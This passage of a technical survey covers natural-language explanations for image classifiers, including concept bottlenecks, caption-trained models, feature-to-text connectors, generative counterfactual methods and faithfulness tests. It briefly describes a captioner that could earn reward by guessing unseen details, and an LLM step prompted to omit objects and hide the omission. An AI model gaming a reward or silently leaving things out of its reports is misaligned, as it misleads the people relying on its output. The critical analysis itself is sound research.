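In 2026, Cagliyan and colleagues used three of these measures to compare the bird concepts of HybridCBM with those of VLG-CBM and CaBM.

| System | Purity | Separation | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| HybridCBM | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| CaBM | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

They conclude that CaBM's phrases suit their classes best, and attribute HybridCBM's high separation partly to the variety term in its loss. The figures don't support much of a ranking. HybridCBM's purity and separation match the values Liu and colleagues reported, but its semantics score is listed as 0.46 instead of their 0.33. Their figure for image relevance is 0.46, so the listed score probably comes from the wrong column.

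Correcting it would only widen CaBM's lead, but the scales also seem to differ. Liu and colleagues found a separation of 0.86 for their fixed phrases, while VLG-CBM's phrases score 0.07 in the newer comparison. Both lists came from language models and both studies used CLIP's text encoder, so a gap this large suggests different calculations or versions of CLIP rather than different phrases. The explanation for HybridCBM's separation also looks weak, because adding the variety term raised it by only 0.2 percentage points, and the fixed phrases had a higher value without that term. High separation isn't necessarily good, since the meaningless vectors had the highest value.

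### CBM-Suite: learning from an unconstrained classifier

Tapli and colleagues also use distillation, but to raise accuracy instead of protecting the text. After training the concept layer, they train the head on the class labels and also on the class scores of a teacher, a linear classifier that uses the backbone's features directly. The head's loss is

L = α(L_class + penalty on the weights) + β · L_teacher

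In its standard form, the teacher term is

L_teacher = T² Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / sᵢ)

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the head give to class i after dividing all class scores by a temperature T. If the teacher's scores for goldfinch, warbler and crow are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The higher temperature makes it easier to see that the teacher finds the bird more like a warbler than a crow. An ordinary class label only says "goldfinch".

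On ImageNet100, the non-linear model gained about three points and reached 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap to its teacher. On Places365, a scene dataset, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 35.4%, while the teacher reached 47.3%. The linear version also improved on ImageNet100, by 2.4 points to 90.4%.

Only the head learns from the teacher, so the concept scores don't drift. But imitating the teacher can lead the head to exploit leakage. Explanation distillation works against leakage, because its frozen copy was never trained on the task's class labels.

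### Training the captioner for a frozen reader

The approaches so far either freeze the captioner or train it together with the classifier. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the captioner and froze the model that reads its captions. The goal was to improve captions, not to explain a classifier, but the same setup could suit a caption bottleneck.

The captioner writes several captions of an image. A language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions from each caption, and the reward is

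reward = number of correct answers / number of questions asked

Training then makes captions with an above-average reward more likely and penalizes moving too far from the original captioner. A filter keeps only questions that a vision-language model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so the reader can't rely on general knowledge. After training on about 75,000 images, a captioner with 3 billion weights became about as informative as a 72-billion-weight model from the same family. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video.

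Because the reader is frozen, the two models can't develop a private code, and the captioner has to use words as the reader already interprets them. The questions also cover many aspects of a picture, so a caption that only stands in for one class name earns little reward.

But the reader can't check the caption against the image. *SafeCap* (2026), which uses a similar arrangement to make vision-language models safer, acknowledges that such a reward cannot by itself identify factual errors. If the question is about the colour of a hidden belly and the expected answer is "yellow", a captioner can earn the reward by guessing the colour from the species. To discourage this, training would have to include questions about unusual or hidden parts.

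### Auditing, reuse and cost

An auditor can test a frozen captioner once, for example on pictures of birds with altered colours, and the results stay valid for every classifier that uses the same captioner and prompt on similar pictures. A trained captioner needs a new test after each training run, because training may have changed how it uses words. The auditor can compare its captions with those of the frozen copy and look for words that appear much more often for one class. This finds changes, but a person still has to judge whether the new wording describes the pictures.

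Frozen captions are also reusable. Nauen and colleagues spent 69 hours captioning ImageNet, but they used the captions in so many experiments that this came to 26 minutes per training run. An XBM generates new sentences throughout its training, and in the published procedure the frozen copy also generates a reference sentence at every step. Yamaguchi and Nishida used a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, and they would have to retrain the decoder for a new set of classes. The difference in computation is smaller at test time because both designs must generate text for each picture, and CaBM does so three or five times.

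Training adds only a few points on the birds and ImageNet, where strong captioners already describe most of what a classifier needs. That gain seems too small to justify the risk that the words' meanings may have shifted. Training is easier to justify for specialised pictures such as the aircraft, where frozen captions miss more. Even there, training LLaVA-1.5 improved a text-only classifier by only 5 points, and using a newer LLaVA, also with training, added just under 5 more. A designer can also avoid the choice by writing a better prompt or adding captions, as CaBM does.

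All of these designs produce a new classifier, so a hospital that wants to know why its existing image classifier flagged a particular scan would have to replace that classifier. Cagliyan and colleagues call this the main limitation of CaBM, which cannot be attached to an existing model to explain its internal features.

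## Putting an existing classifier's features into words

Explaining an existing classifier in words, without replacing it, requires an outside source that links its features to language, because the classifier learned only from images and class numbers. Two photographs of goldfinches may have similar feature vectors, but nothing in the network links those vectors to the word "yellow".

Some methods link the classifier's features to words with a connector, an extra network that converts the features into a form a language model or text encoder can process, without changing the classifier's weights. The connector learns which words go with which features from its own training data, so its explanations may reflect that data more than the classifier. Other methods alter images or generate new ones and record how the classifier responds, so the words only have to describe the images.

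### TExplain: a translator trained on captions

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) connects a frozen Vision Transformer to a frozen language model, BERT. The Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and computes 577 vectors of 768 numbers each. A three-layer translator network converts these vectors into input for BERT, which writes a sentence. Training adjusts only the translator, so that BERT gives a high probability to the image's caption. The training data contained about 14 million items from five collections of captioned images.

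To explain a picture, the program samples 1,000 sentences, discards the rarer words and displays the rest as a word cloud. This filtering removes spurious words that BERT generates only occasionally, but not a bias that affects most of the sentences.

For a steam locomotive, the cloud included "smoke", "train" and "track". The classifier gave the same label after the researchers hid the locomotive, so it evidently uses the background. The cloud alone would be weak evidence of this, because the translator learned to reproduce captions, and captions of locomotives mention tracks whether or not a classifier uses them. In a standard Vision Transformer, the head also receives only one of the 577 vectors, so the translator may draw words from information the head never receives.

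Taghanaki and colleagues also used the word clouds to repair a classifier. In the training pictures of Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. The team selected the training pictures whose most frequent word was not "bird", masked the region matching that word, and trained the classifier further on the masked pictures. Accuracy on the worst group of test pictures rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. But an earlier method that masks every training picture without using words reached 95.2%, and the results varied by several points between runs, so it is unclear how much the words contributed.

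Their other checks mostly test whether the words fit the picture, a test an ordinary captioner would also pass. They recommend further checks to keep the language model's biases out of the explanation.

### Text-to-Concept: an affine map into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used a much simpler connector, a single layer that computes

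h(z) = Wz + b

from the classifier's features z. Training chooses W and b to minimise the average of

|Wz + b − v|²

where v is CLIP's vector for the same image. This takes neither captions nor labels. Afterwards, h(z) lies in CLIP's space, where the program can compare it with the text vector of any phrase.

A map of this form, called affine, can only mix, rescale and shift the features. Moayeri and colleagues chose it because a more flexible network might change the features' meaning. Such a network could recognise a goldfinch from the features and then output everything CLIP associates with goldfinches.

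The simple map works surprisingly well. The ImageNet classes that best matched the phrase "red food" included American lobster, and the lobster pictures least similar to the phrase showed uncooked lobsters. With the map, classifiers trained only on ImageNet could sort pictures into new categories by name. A few did better than the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors, particularly at recognising colours, which suggests that the map passes on some of the classifier's own information instead of just imitating CLIP.

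On RIVAL10, an image dataset with labelled attributes, the similarities had an AUROC of 0.8, meaning that a random picture with an attribute scored higher than a random picture without it about 80% of the time. A concept bottleneck model built on these similarities classified 93.8% of the pictures correctly.

The map can also be used to turn a classifier's weights into text. Moayeri and colleagues took the weight vectors from the heads of three ImageNet classifiers, mapped them into CLIP's space and had GPT-2 write text to match. People judged that the text described the right class in over 92% of cases. Translating these vectors is more useful than translating the features of a whole picture, because the vectors determine the class scores. But a text that fits the class may still leave out an unwanted shortcut that the classifier uses.

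Concept-based methods still rely on such maps. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) learns a map in each direction. It also notes that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, so even a perfect map onto the image vectors would not place a picture's vector next to the vector of its description.

An affine map can also lose information that the classifier uses. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and this CLIP model's vectors have 512 entries, so the map discards at least 1,536 independent directions. If the hospital's classifier recognises a disease by a mark that one scanner leaves on its images, and CLIP does not represent that mark, no phrase will reveal that the classifier relies on it.

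### In the picture but not in the decision

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) argues that translating all of a picture's features into words describes what is visible instead of what led to the prediction. In its example, Text-to-Concept returned "cushions" for a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled "cat".

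For example, suppose a classifier has two features, one that responds to whiskers and one that responds to cushions, and a picture has the values (1, 3). If the head's weights for "cat" are (2, 0), the class score is 2 and the cushion feature contributes nothing. But if the connector maps the features unchanged into a space where "whiskers" is (1, 0) and "cushions" is (0, 1), the picture's cosine similarities to the two words are 0.32 and 0.95, so the explanation is "cushions".

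Yamauchi and colleagues therefore isolate the relevant features before translating them:

1. Integrated Gradients, applied to the features instead of the pixels, finds the six units that contributed most to the class score.
2. An optimisation generates a "concept image" that activates these units strongly.
3. The classifier computes the features of the concept image, and an affine map takes them into CLIP's space.
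4. The program chooses the most similar phrases from a list of 130.

For the cat, the result was "whisker spots". The concept images kept the original prediction in 92% of cases for a ResNet-50, but in only 11% for a Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer figure rose to 99% when the method used the units of a sparse autoencoder instead.

The list of phrases brings back part of the problem. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the predicted class, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the picture and the class, so most of the candidates for a cat are things people associate with cats. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses another remedy, choosing phrases by their effect on the prediction.

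### TextUnlock: learning from the classifier's own outputs

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object to the connector's training data. A connector trained on captions learns what annotators wanted to mention. If it learns from CLIP instead, it interprets the classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity and can inherit CLIP's faults, such as being misled by writing in a picture. Sammani et al. consider this hardly different from replacing the classifier with one built on CLIP.

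Their connector, TextUnlock, learns only from the classifier's own outputs and the names of its classes. A frozen text encoder, MiniLM, turns "an image of a goldfinch" and a similar line for every other class into vectors u₁ to u_K with 384 entries each. A small trainable network turns the features of a picture into a vector f̃ of the same length. The score of class i is the cosine similarity of f̃ and uᵢ, written

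sᵢ = f̃ · uᵢ

for vectors of length 1. If oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gives to class i, training minimises

L = −Σ oᵢ ln(e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ)

over the training images. The loss is lowest when the new probabilities equal the old ones. For two classes with original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.33 if the connector reproduces them and 0.69 if it gives 0.5 to each. No image labels enter the formula, so the connector learns the classifier's mistakes along with its correct answers.

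Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Most of the classifiers lost less than 0.4 percentage points. The largest loss was 0.82 points, and one classifier gained 0.18. Two classifiers can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so a better test would count how often they agree on individual pictures.

Once f̃ lies in the text encoder's space, the program can compare it with the vector for any word. The vector for "goldfish" should lie near those for words such as "fins", "freshwater" and "orange", so a picture mapped close to "goldfish" should also be close to these words.

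### Class weights derived from text

Sammani and colleagues use this to build a concept bottleneck model, U-F²-CBM, without further training. The concept set contains the 20,000 most common English words. For each class, a filter removes the words in the class name, its synonyms, broader categories and related species, so the model cannot use "fish" to explain "tiger shark".

Let C be the matrix with one concept vector per row and U the matrix with one class vector per row. The concept scores are f̃Cᵀ, the similarities between the picture and the words. The weights that connect concepts to classes are CUᵀ, the similarities between the words and the class names. Multiplying the two gives the class scores:

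s = (f̃Cᵀ)(CUᵀ) = f̃(CᵀC)Uᵀ

If CᵀC is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this becomes f̃Uᵀ, the classifier that TextUnlock produced. Its predictions match those of the original classifier to the extent that TextUnlock copied the original.

The table shows ImageNet accuracy at each stage.

| Classifier | Original | After TextUnlock | U-F²-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.8% | 73.9% |
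| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.2% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, 384-pixel images | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.4% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by another one to two points because CᵀC is not the identity for real words. These models are still more accurate than earlier bottleneck models built on CLIP, mainly because they start from classifiers specialised for ImageNet.

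### What the concepts then explain

The formula that preserves accuracy also makes the explanation doubtful. Suppose the text space has two dimensions, the picture's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and "goldfinch" is (1, 0), so the direct class score is 0.6. We then insert three concept vectors spread evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). They contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, for a total of 0.9. The total is 1.5 times the direct score for every picture and every class, because CᵀC is 1.5 times the identity, where the rows of C are the concept vectors. The predictions therefore stay the same, whatever words the three vectors stand for.

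In the same way, 20,000 vectors in random directions would make CᵀC roughly 52 times the identity. This is a new form of the linear collapse behind leakage. It may also explain why common words gave higher accuracy with ViT-B/16 (79.3%) than concepts a language model had written for ImageNet (76.4%). A long and varied list probably covers the space more evenly, but that isn't evidence that its words are better reasons.

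The weights CUᵀ come from the text encoder alone. "Fins" has the same weight for "goldfish" in every classifier, even one that recognises goldfish by their bowls. Only the concept scores depend on the classifier, and they add less than one might expect. If the class vectors span the text space, as 1,000 names in 384 dimensions very probably do, every concept vector is a weighted sum of them:

c = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_Ku_K

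The concept score is then

f̃ · c = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_Ks_K

which is a mixture of the class scores, in proportions that the text encoder determines. Two pictures with the same class scores must get the same explanation. If hiding a goldfinch's belly leaves the class scores unchanged, it also leaves the score for "yellow" unchanged. The method thus translates the classifier's answers more than the features behind them.

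With few classes, the problem is instead that the loss constrains f̃ too little. If the hospital's classifier distinguishes only two conditions, the loss depends only on how f̃ relates to two name vectors. This leaves the other 382 dimensions largely free, but the concept scores depend on them too.

The errors Sammani and colleagues report fit this analysis. For the duck called a drake, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the rapper Drake than with the bird. For the African grey parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". An image classifier trained without text cannot have learned these associations. Sammani and colleagues reply that the wrong words account for only about 0.01% of the class score and that a concept set made for ImageNet reduces the problem. But an equal share among 20,000 concepts would be 0.005%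 each, and users see only the top concepts.

In their most interesting explanation, the top concept for a dumbbell was a lifting arm. ImageNet's pictures of dumbbells often include an arm, so the classifier may well have learned to use the arm as a shortcut for recognizing them. But a text encoder also associates dumbbells with lifting, so the explanation might be the same for a classifier trained on dumbbells without arms.

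In an intervention test with 50 concepts for ten classes, setting the scores of the correct class's five concepts to zero lowered accuracy by about 20 points. This shows that the bottleneck model depends on these concepts, as its formula requires. The same intervention can't be run on the original classifier because it has no concept scores to change.

### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

When CLIP itself is the classifier, its features already share a space with text. The class score is the similarity v · t between an image vector v and the vector t of a class name, but the 1,024 separate products in this sum have no names. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, rewrite the sum in terms of concepts. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix A with one column per concept and multiplies both vectors by it. If the results are p =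 vA for the image and q = tA for the class, the new class score is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

A concept contributes strongly when it fits both the image and the class name. The predictions match CLIP's if AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, the same condition as for CᵀC. The difference is that EZPC trains its matrix. The columns start as CLIP's text vectors for phrases such as "has feathers", and the loss is

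L = L_match + λ L_recon

where L_match penalises columns for moving away from these text vectors, and L_recon is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new class probabilities and CLIP's.

The two terms conflict. Ozdemir and colleagues trained A on 80% of the classes and calculated the harmonic mean of the accuracy on those classes and the accuracy on the rest. On 100 ImageNet classes, CLIP scored 69.3%. EZPC scored 35.8% with λ at 0.01, which keeps the columns close to the text vectors. It scored 68.2% with λ at 1 and 69.2% with λ at 100, but at 100 the top reasons included unrelated concepts. So the named vectors alone do not reproduce CLIP's predictions, and adjusting them makes their names less accurate.

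At the recommended settings, EZPC stayed within about one point of CLIP on four datasets and fell five points behind on the full ImageNet. It adds almost no computing time. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, which is true of EZPC's own predictions. The explanations apply to CLIP only where the two models agree, and even then CLIP may arrive at the same answer differently.

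Some of the words clearly describe the class instead of the picture. A photograph of the sea got "a hammock" although none was visible. The cardinal, a red bird, got "a red crest on the head" but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. A concept's contribution is the product of how well it fits the image and how well it fits the class name, so a concept that fits the class name very well can rank highly with weak support from the image.

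### StylEx: finding the change before the word

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) looked for visible changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer, rather than translating the classifier's features. Their system, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, an image generator with many internal controls called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one property of the picture, such as pupil size.

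An ordinary generator may omit small details that the classifier uses. StylEx therefore trains the generator with an encoder so that together they can reconstruct a real picture, and it penalises reconstructions whose class probabilities differ from the original's. The classifier stays frozen. A search then raises and lowers each coordinate, measures the average change in the class score, and selects the coordinate with the largest effect. It sets aside the pictures that this coordinate explains and repeats the process on the rest.

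The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick or healthy leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

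The classifier has to take part in the training because, without it, the generator drew only healthy retinas. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that reversing 94% of the classifier's decisions required changing 40 coordinates.

With StylEx, people supply all the words by watching animations of a change and naming it. All participants used the word "glasses" for the most influential coordinate of the age classifier, and the descriptions of nearly every other coordinate in the study also had a word in common. People name the changes only after the search has selected them, so human associations cannot affect the selection. They can still make the name too narrow, for instance if people call a coordinate "glasses" when it also ages the skin slightly.

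### DiffEx: testing a list of named attributes

Naming coordinates by hand is slow, and each classifier needs its own generator. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, reverse the order. In their system, DiffEx, a vision-language model looks at sample pictures and writes a hierarchy of attributes, such as facial hair, beard and goatee. An existing image editor based on the generator Stable Diffusion XL applies each attribute s to N pictures, and the program computes the average class score

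f(s) = (1/N) Σ score(edited picture)

The search keeps the best broad attributes, tests their subtypes and continues only with those that score higher than the broader attribute. It can find, for example, that a particular style of beard affects an age classifier more than a full beard does. It also tests combinations. For one face, a hairband or a different lip colour alone hardly changed the classifier's age prediction, but together they clearly shifted it towards younger.

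Adding a collar to the picture made a classifier more likely to answer "dog". This bias is plausible, since dogs wear collars more often than cats in photographs. This result is better evidence of the bias than a word cloud containing "collar" would be, because the classifier's answer changed with the picture.

The vision-language model's associations still limit what DiffEx can find. If the list omits the scanner's mark, the search won't test it. An edit may also change more than the attribute it is named for. Participants rated how well the edits left other features unchanged at about 3.2 out of 5, so part of an effect may come from an unnamed change.

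Kazimi and colleagues also asked 35 people to identify the attribute that explained an edited bird picture. Participants were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM. But with DiffEx they saw the attribute's name next to the picture, so the comparison is weak evidence of how clear the explanations are.

### DEXTER: searching for a prompt that excites a class

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, explain a class without using any real pictures. Their pipeline starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a" followed by blanks:

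1. BERT fills the blanks. A short list of trainable vectors in front of the sentence influences which words it chooses.
2. As in explanation bottleneck models, the Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through this choice.
3. Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the sentence.
4. The frozen classifier processes the picture. The loss is −ln P(class), and its gradient runs back through the whole chain to the trainable vectors.

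This gradient is too weak on its own, so the program also stores the words that have worked best on average and trains BERT to pick them more often. Producing a prompt takes about ten minutes per class. GPT-4o mini then captions 50 pictures generated from the prompt and uses the captions to write a report on the class.

For 30 ImageNet classes, the classifier recognised the intended class in 75% of pictures generated from optimised prompts, compared with 65% when the prompt was "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The gain came almost entirely from the 15 classes that the classifier tends to recognise by their surroundings, where the rate rose from 43% to 63%.

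The words also helped to find groups of images that a classifier handles badly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, few blond people are men, and a standard classifier for hair colour was only 47.7% accurate on its worst group. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words DEXTER found to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier to improve its accuracy on the worst one. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.3%, slightly above the 90.0% of a method that was given the true groups. On Waterbirds, DEXTER reached 90.5%, below the best earlier result of 92.4%.

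The reports call for more caution than the prompts. The search tests whether a picture as a whole activates the class, but Stable Diffusion adds details that weren't in the prompt, and the captioner describes those too. If the prompt contains "sled", the generator will probably draw snow. As in the cushion problem, snow may then appear in the report even if it has no effect on the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked for this by extracting visual cues from each report and adding them to the simple prompt. This raised the share of generated pictures that the classifier recognised from 64.7% to 81.1%. Recognition improved for 20 of the 30 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where cues such as people in dark clothing lowered recognition from 85% to 68%.

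They conclude that the reports are strongly grounded in the classifier. The test supports this only in part, because a cue can also help the generator draw the object. The prompt "A picture of a puck" never produced a picture that the classifier recognised as a hockey puck, but adding ice hockey players to the prompt raised the rate to 79%. The classifier may rely on the players, or Stable Diffusion may draw a recognisable puck only when the prompt mentions the game. Removing the players from the pictures would help decide between these explanations. The classes whose rates didn't change provide little evidence either, since most were already at 100%.

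### Changing the classifier while keeping the words

Researchers can separate the classifier's associations from those of the other models by changing only the classifier and keeping the class names and explanation method the same. If the explanation doesn't change after a relevant change to the classifier, it must come from something other than the classifier.

Carnemolla and colleagues made such a comparison with two classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men among the younger people and too many women among the older ones. A hundred participants, who knew about the bias, rated how well DEXTER's reports identified its presence or absence. The average rating was about 4.2 out of 5 for the biased classifier and 3.9 for the balanced one. The reports therefore seem to depend on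 the classifier, at least for a bias as easy to draw and describe as gender.

They also started the search for some classes with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts worked as well as before, so the starting word had little lasting influence. This result does not rule out a bias that BERT or Stable Diffusion adds at every step.

TextUnlock would benefit from the same comparison. Two classifiers with the same class names would have the same weights CUᵀ, so any difference between their explanations could come only from the concept scores. Training a dumbbell classifier on pictures without arms could show whether the lifting arm came from the images or from the text encoder.

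StylEx is the best fit for the hospital because it can learn to draw the relevant scans and tests every change on the classifier. But the hospital would have to train a generator, and its doctors would have to name the changes. DiffEx and DEXTER supply words automatically but depend on a general image generator that may draw scans badly. An affine map takes much less compute to train and can suggest what to look for. Before anyone treats its words as the classifier's reasons, they should change the named property in a scan and check whether the prediction changes.

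## Faithfulness: whether the words give the real reasons

An explanation such as "goldfinch, because it has a yellow belly" can be good in four ways. It can be true of the image, typical of the class, plausible (it convinces a reader) or faithful (it names what drove the prediction). Researchers often measure one of these qualities and draw conclusions about another.

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs in which most goldfinches sit at garden feeders, and it learns to recognise goldfinches by the feeder. The explanation for a new photograph of a goldfinch at a feeder is "yellow belly". This is true of the photograph, typical of goldfinches and plausible to a birdwatcher, but it isn't faithful, because recolouring the belly leaves the prediction unchanged while removing the feeder changes it. "Because of the feeder" would be faithful, though few readers would find it a convincing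 reason to name a species.

### Sentences that fit the image and the class

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguished two kinds of explanation. An "introspection" explanation describes how the network arrived at its answer, for instance because a certain filter activated strongly. A "justification" explanation describes visible evidence compatible with the answer. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

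Their system writes a sentence one word at a time. It receives the features of a bird classifier with 84% accuracy, together with the class that the classifier predicted. Training minimises

L = −Σ ln P(next word | earlier words, image, class) − λR

The sum trains the system to reproduce the five descriptions that people had written for each photograph. R rewards it for naming distinctive features, and is the probability that a separate text classifier gives to the correct species based on the generated sentence. "A black bird" gets a low reward because it fits many species, while "a black bird with a red eye" suggests the bronzed cowbird. The gradient can't pass through the choice of words, as in explanation bottleneck models, so the training generates whole sentences and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward.

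Two experienced birdwatchers then ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. Lower ranks are better, and each version would average 3 if the birdwatchers had no preference. The full system averaged 2.78, a version given only the class averaged 2.92, and one given only the image averaged 3.11. The class-only version came second even though it writes the same sentence for every picture of a species, so a sentence can satisfy experts fairly well without depending on the picture.

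The class label can also override the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow "painted bunting", the sentence mentioned colours the bird did not have.

None of these tests measures whether the sentences give the classifier's reasons, and the design means they can hardly reflect those reasons. The sentence generator receives the features and the predicted class, but not the head's weights. If someone replaced the head with one that relies on the feeder and gives the same answer, the generator would receive the same input and write the same sentence.

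### Describing the neurons that mattered

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, start from the network's internal computation. Their pipeline explains an existing convolutional network in four steps:

1. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons. The program selects the ten neurons with the largest shares.
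2. MILAN, the method that describes single units, writes a phrase for each neuron based on the training images that activate it most.
3. The program divides the picture into nine areas and records those where the neuron's activation exceeds half its maximum.
4. GPT-4 turns the phrases and positions into a short text.

For a photograph of a lakeside, the text mentioned water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom.

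In a test of faithfulness, annotators read an explanation from the pipeline and chose up to five neurons from a list that gave MILAN's descriptions of them. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the prediction in 66% of cases, compared with 20% and 19% when the explanations came from two methods that resemble captioning.

However, the explanations and the list share MILAN's vocabulary, which gives the pipeline an advantage. The test is also weak evidence that the words are right. If MILAN had called the water neuron "clocks", the text would probably mention clocks, the annotator would choose "clocks" from the list, and switching off the neuron would have the same effect.

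A second test depends more on the meaning of the words. Annotators covered the parts of the picture that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the picture's area. This changed 88% of predictions with the pipeline's explanations, compared with 50% and 60% for the other methods. But the pipeline writes longer explanations that mention more places, so the annotators probably covered more of the picture. A comparison with random rectangles of the same total size would show how much this matters.

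The last step of the pipeline makes the explanations more plausible but less faithful. GPT-4 is prompted to leave out detected objects that don't fit the class, such as animal heads for "dentist", and never to mention the omission. If such an object did drive the prediction, a user looking for faults in the classifier would most need to know about it. Annotators compared the texts with the information GPT-4 had received and found omissions in 44% and inventions in 8%. With the open model Llama 3 70B, 46% of the texts contained inventions.

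Ten people rated how convincing the explanations were. The pipeline averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.1 and 2.3. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not completely faithful, because both the selection of neurons and their descriptions can be wrong.

### TEXTER: a false description can be faithful

TEXTER is the method by Yamauchi and colleagues that returned "whisker spots" for the cat. It generates a concept image from the influential units and matches phrases to that image instead of to the photograph.

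In one example from Yamauchi and colleagues, a classifier called a water snake a stick insect, and TEXTER's phrases for this answer included "slender antennae". A snake has no antennae, but they suggest that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for an insect's limbs. If they are right, the phrase gives a fair idea of why the classifier made the mistake even though it is false of the image, and a filter that removed every false phrase would remove it.

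Most of their measurements compare phrases with pictures, and the result depends on which pictures they use. The table shows the average CLIP similarity for explanations of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The random phrases come from the same candidate lists.

| Pictures used for comparison | Random phrases | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEXTER's concept images | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
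| Original photographs | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |

Each method scores best on the kind of picture used to select its phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures do not directly test causal faithfulness.

They therefore added a test in which a segmentation model finds the region that matches each phrase and the program gradually deletes it. A lower class score during deletion means the region mattered more. For the ResNet-50, the average was 0.280 with TEXTER, 0.308 with Text-To-Concept and 0.300 with random phrases. TEXTER's advantage is small, and the test can't distinguish between phrases that cover the same pixels, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

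### CAuSE: a causal condition in the training

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains an explanation generator under a causal constraint, for classifiers that take an image together with text, such as a meme or a question about a photograph. A small network converts the frozen classifier's internal vector c into the first input of GPT-2, which then writes the predicted class and a reason.

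During training, another network called the aggregator converts GPT-2's output back into a vector of the same size as c. A copy of the classifier's head predicts the class from this vector. The loss has four parts:

L = L_words + L_same + L_weights + L_swap

L_words trains GPT-2 to reproduce reference explanations. L_same penalises differences in class probabilities between the copy and the original head, and L_weights penalises differences in their weights.

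L_swap is the causal part. The program runs one example through both heads and stores the activations of a random 20% of the neurons. It then runs a second example and overwrites the same neurons with the stored values. L_swap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two heads' class probabilities after the swap. If the original head gives 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 and the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the penalty is 0.083. Two networks can give the same answers through different internal steps, and swapping activations is likely to reveal the difference.

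Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that, if training fully succeeds, the explainer has the same causal structure as the classifier. But the proof covers the whole chain, including the aggregator and the copied head, and the finished system uses neither. The aggregator also receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, not just the words it picks. These tens of thousands of graded numbers can carry c through the chain whatever the sentence means, which is the same weakness as leakage through concept scores.

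Only L_words directly concerns the meaning of the reasons, and it trains GPT-2 to imitate explanations that people or GPT-4o wrote. These explanations describe why an answer is right, but their writers did not know how the classifier reached it.

The main measure of faithfulness checks whether the explanation names the class the classifier predicted. A stricter version changes c until the classifier switches to another class, then checks whether the class named in the explanation switches too. The score also accounts for how often the explanation names a valid class. By this measure, CAuSE scored higher than two versions without the swap and weight terms in ten of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. For the classifier VisualBERT on questions about photographs, it scored 40.2, compared with 9.9 and 11.4 for the other two versions.

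The class named in the text thus follows the classifier more closely. The measure leaves out everything after "because". CAuSE correctly wrote "offensive" for a meme that the reference explanation called antisemitic, but it referred to stereotypes about Muslims, and its explanation still counts as faithful.

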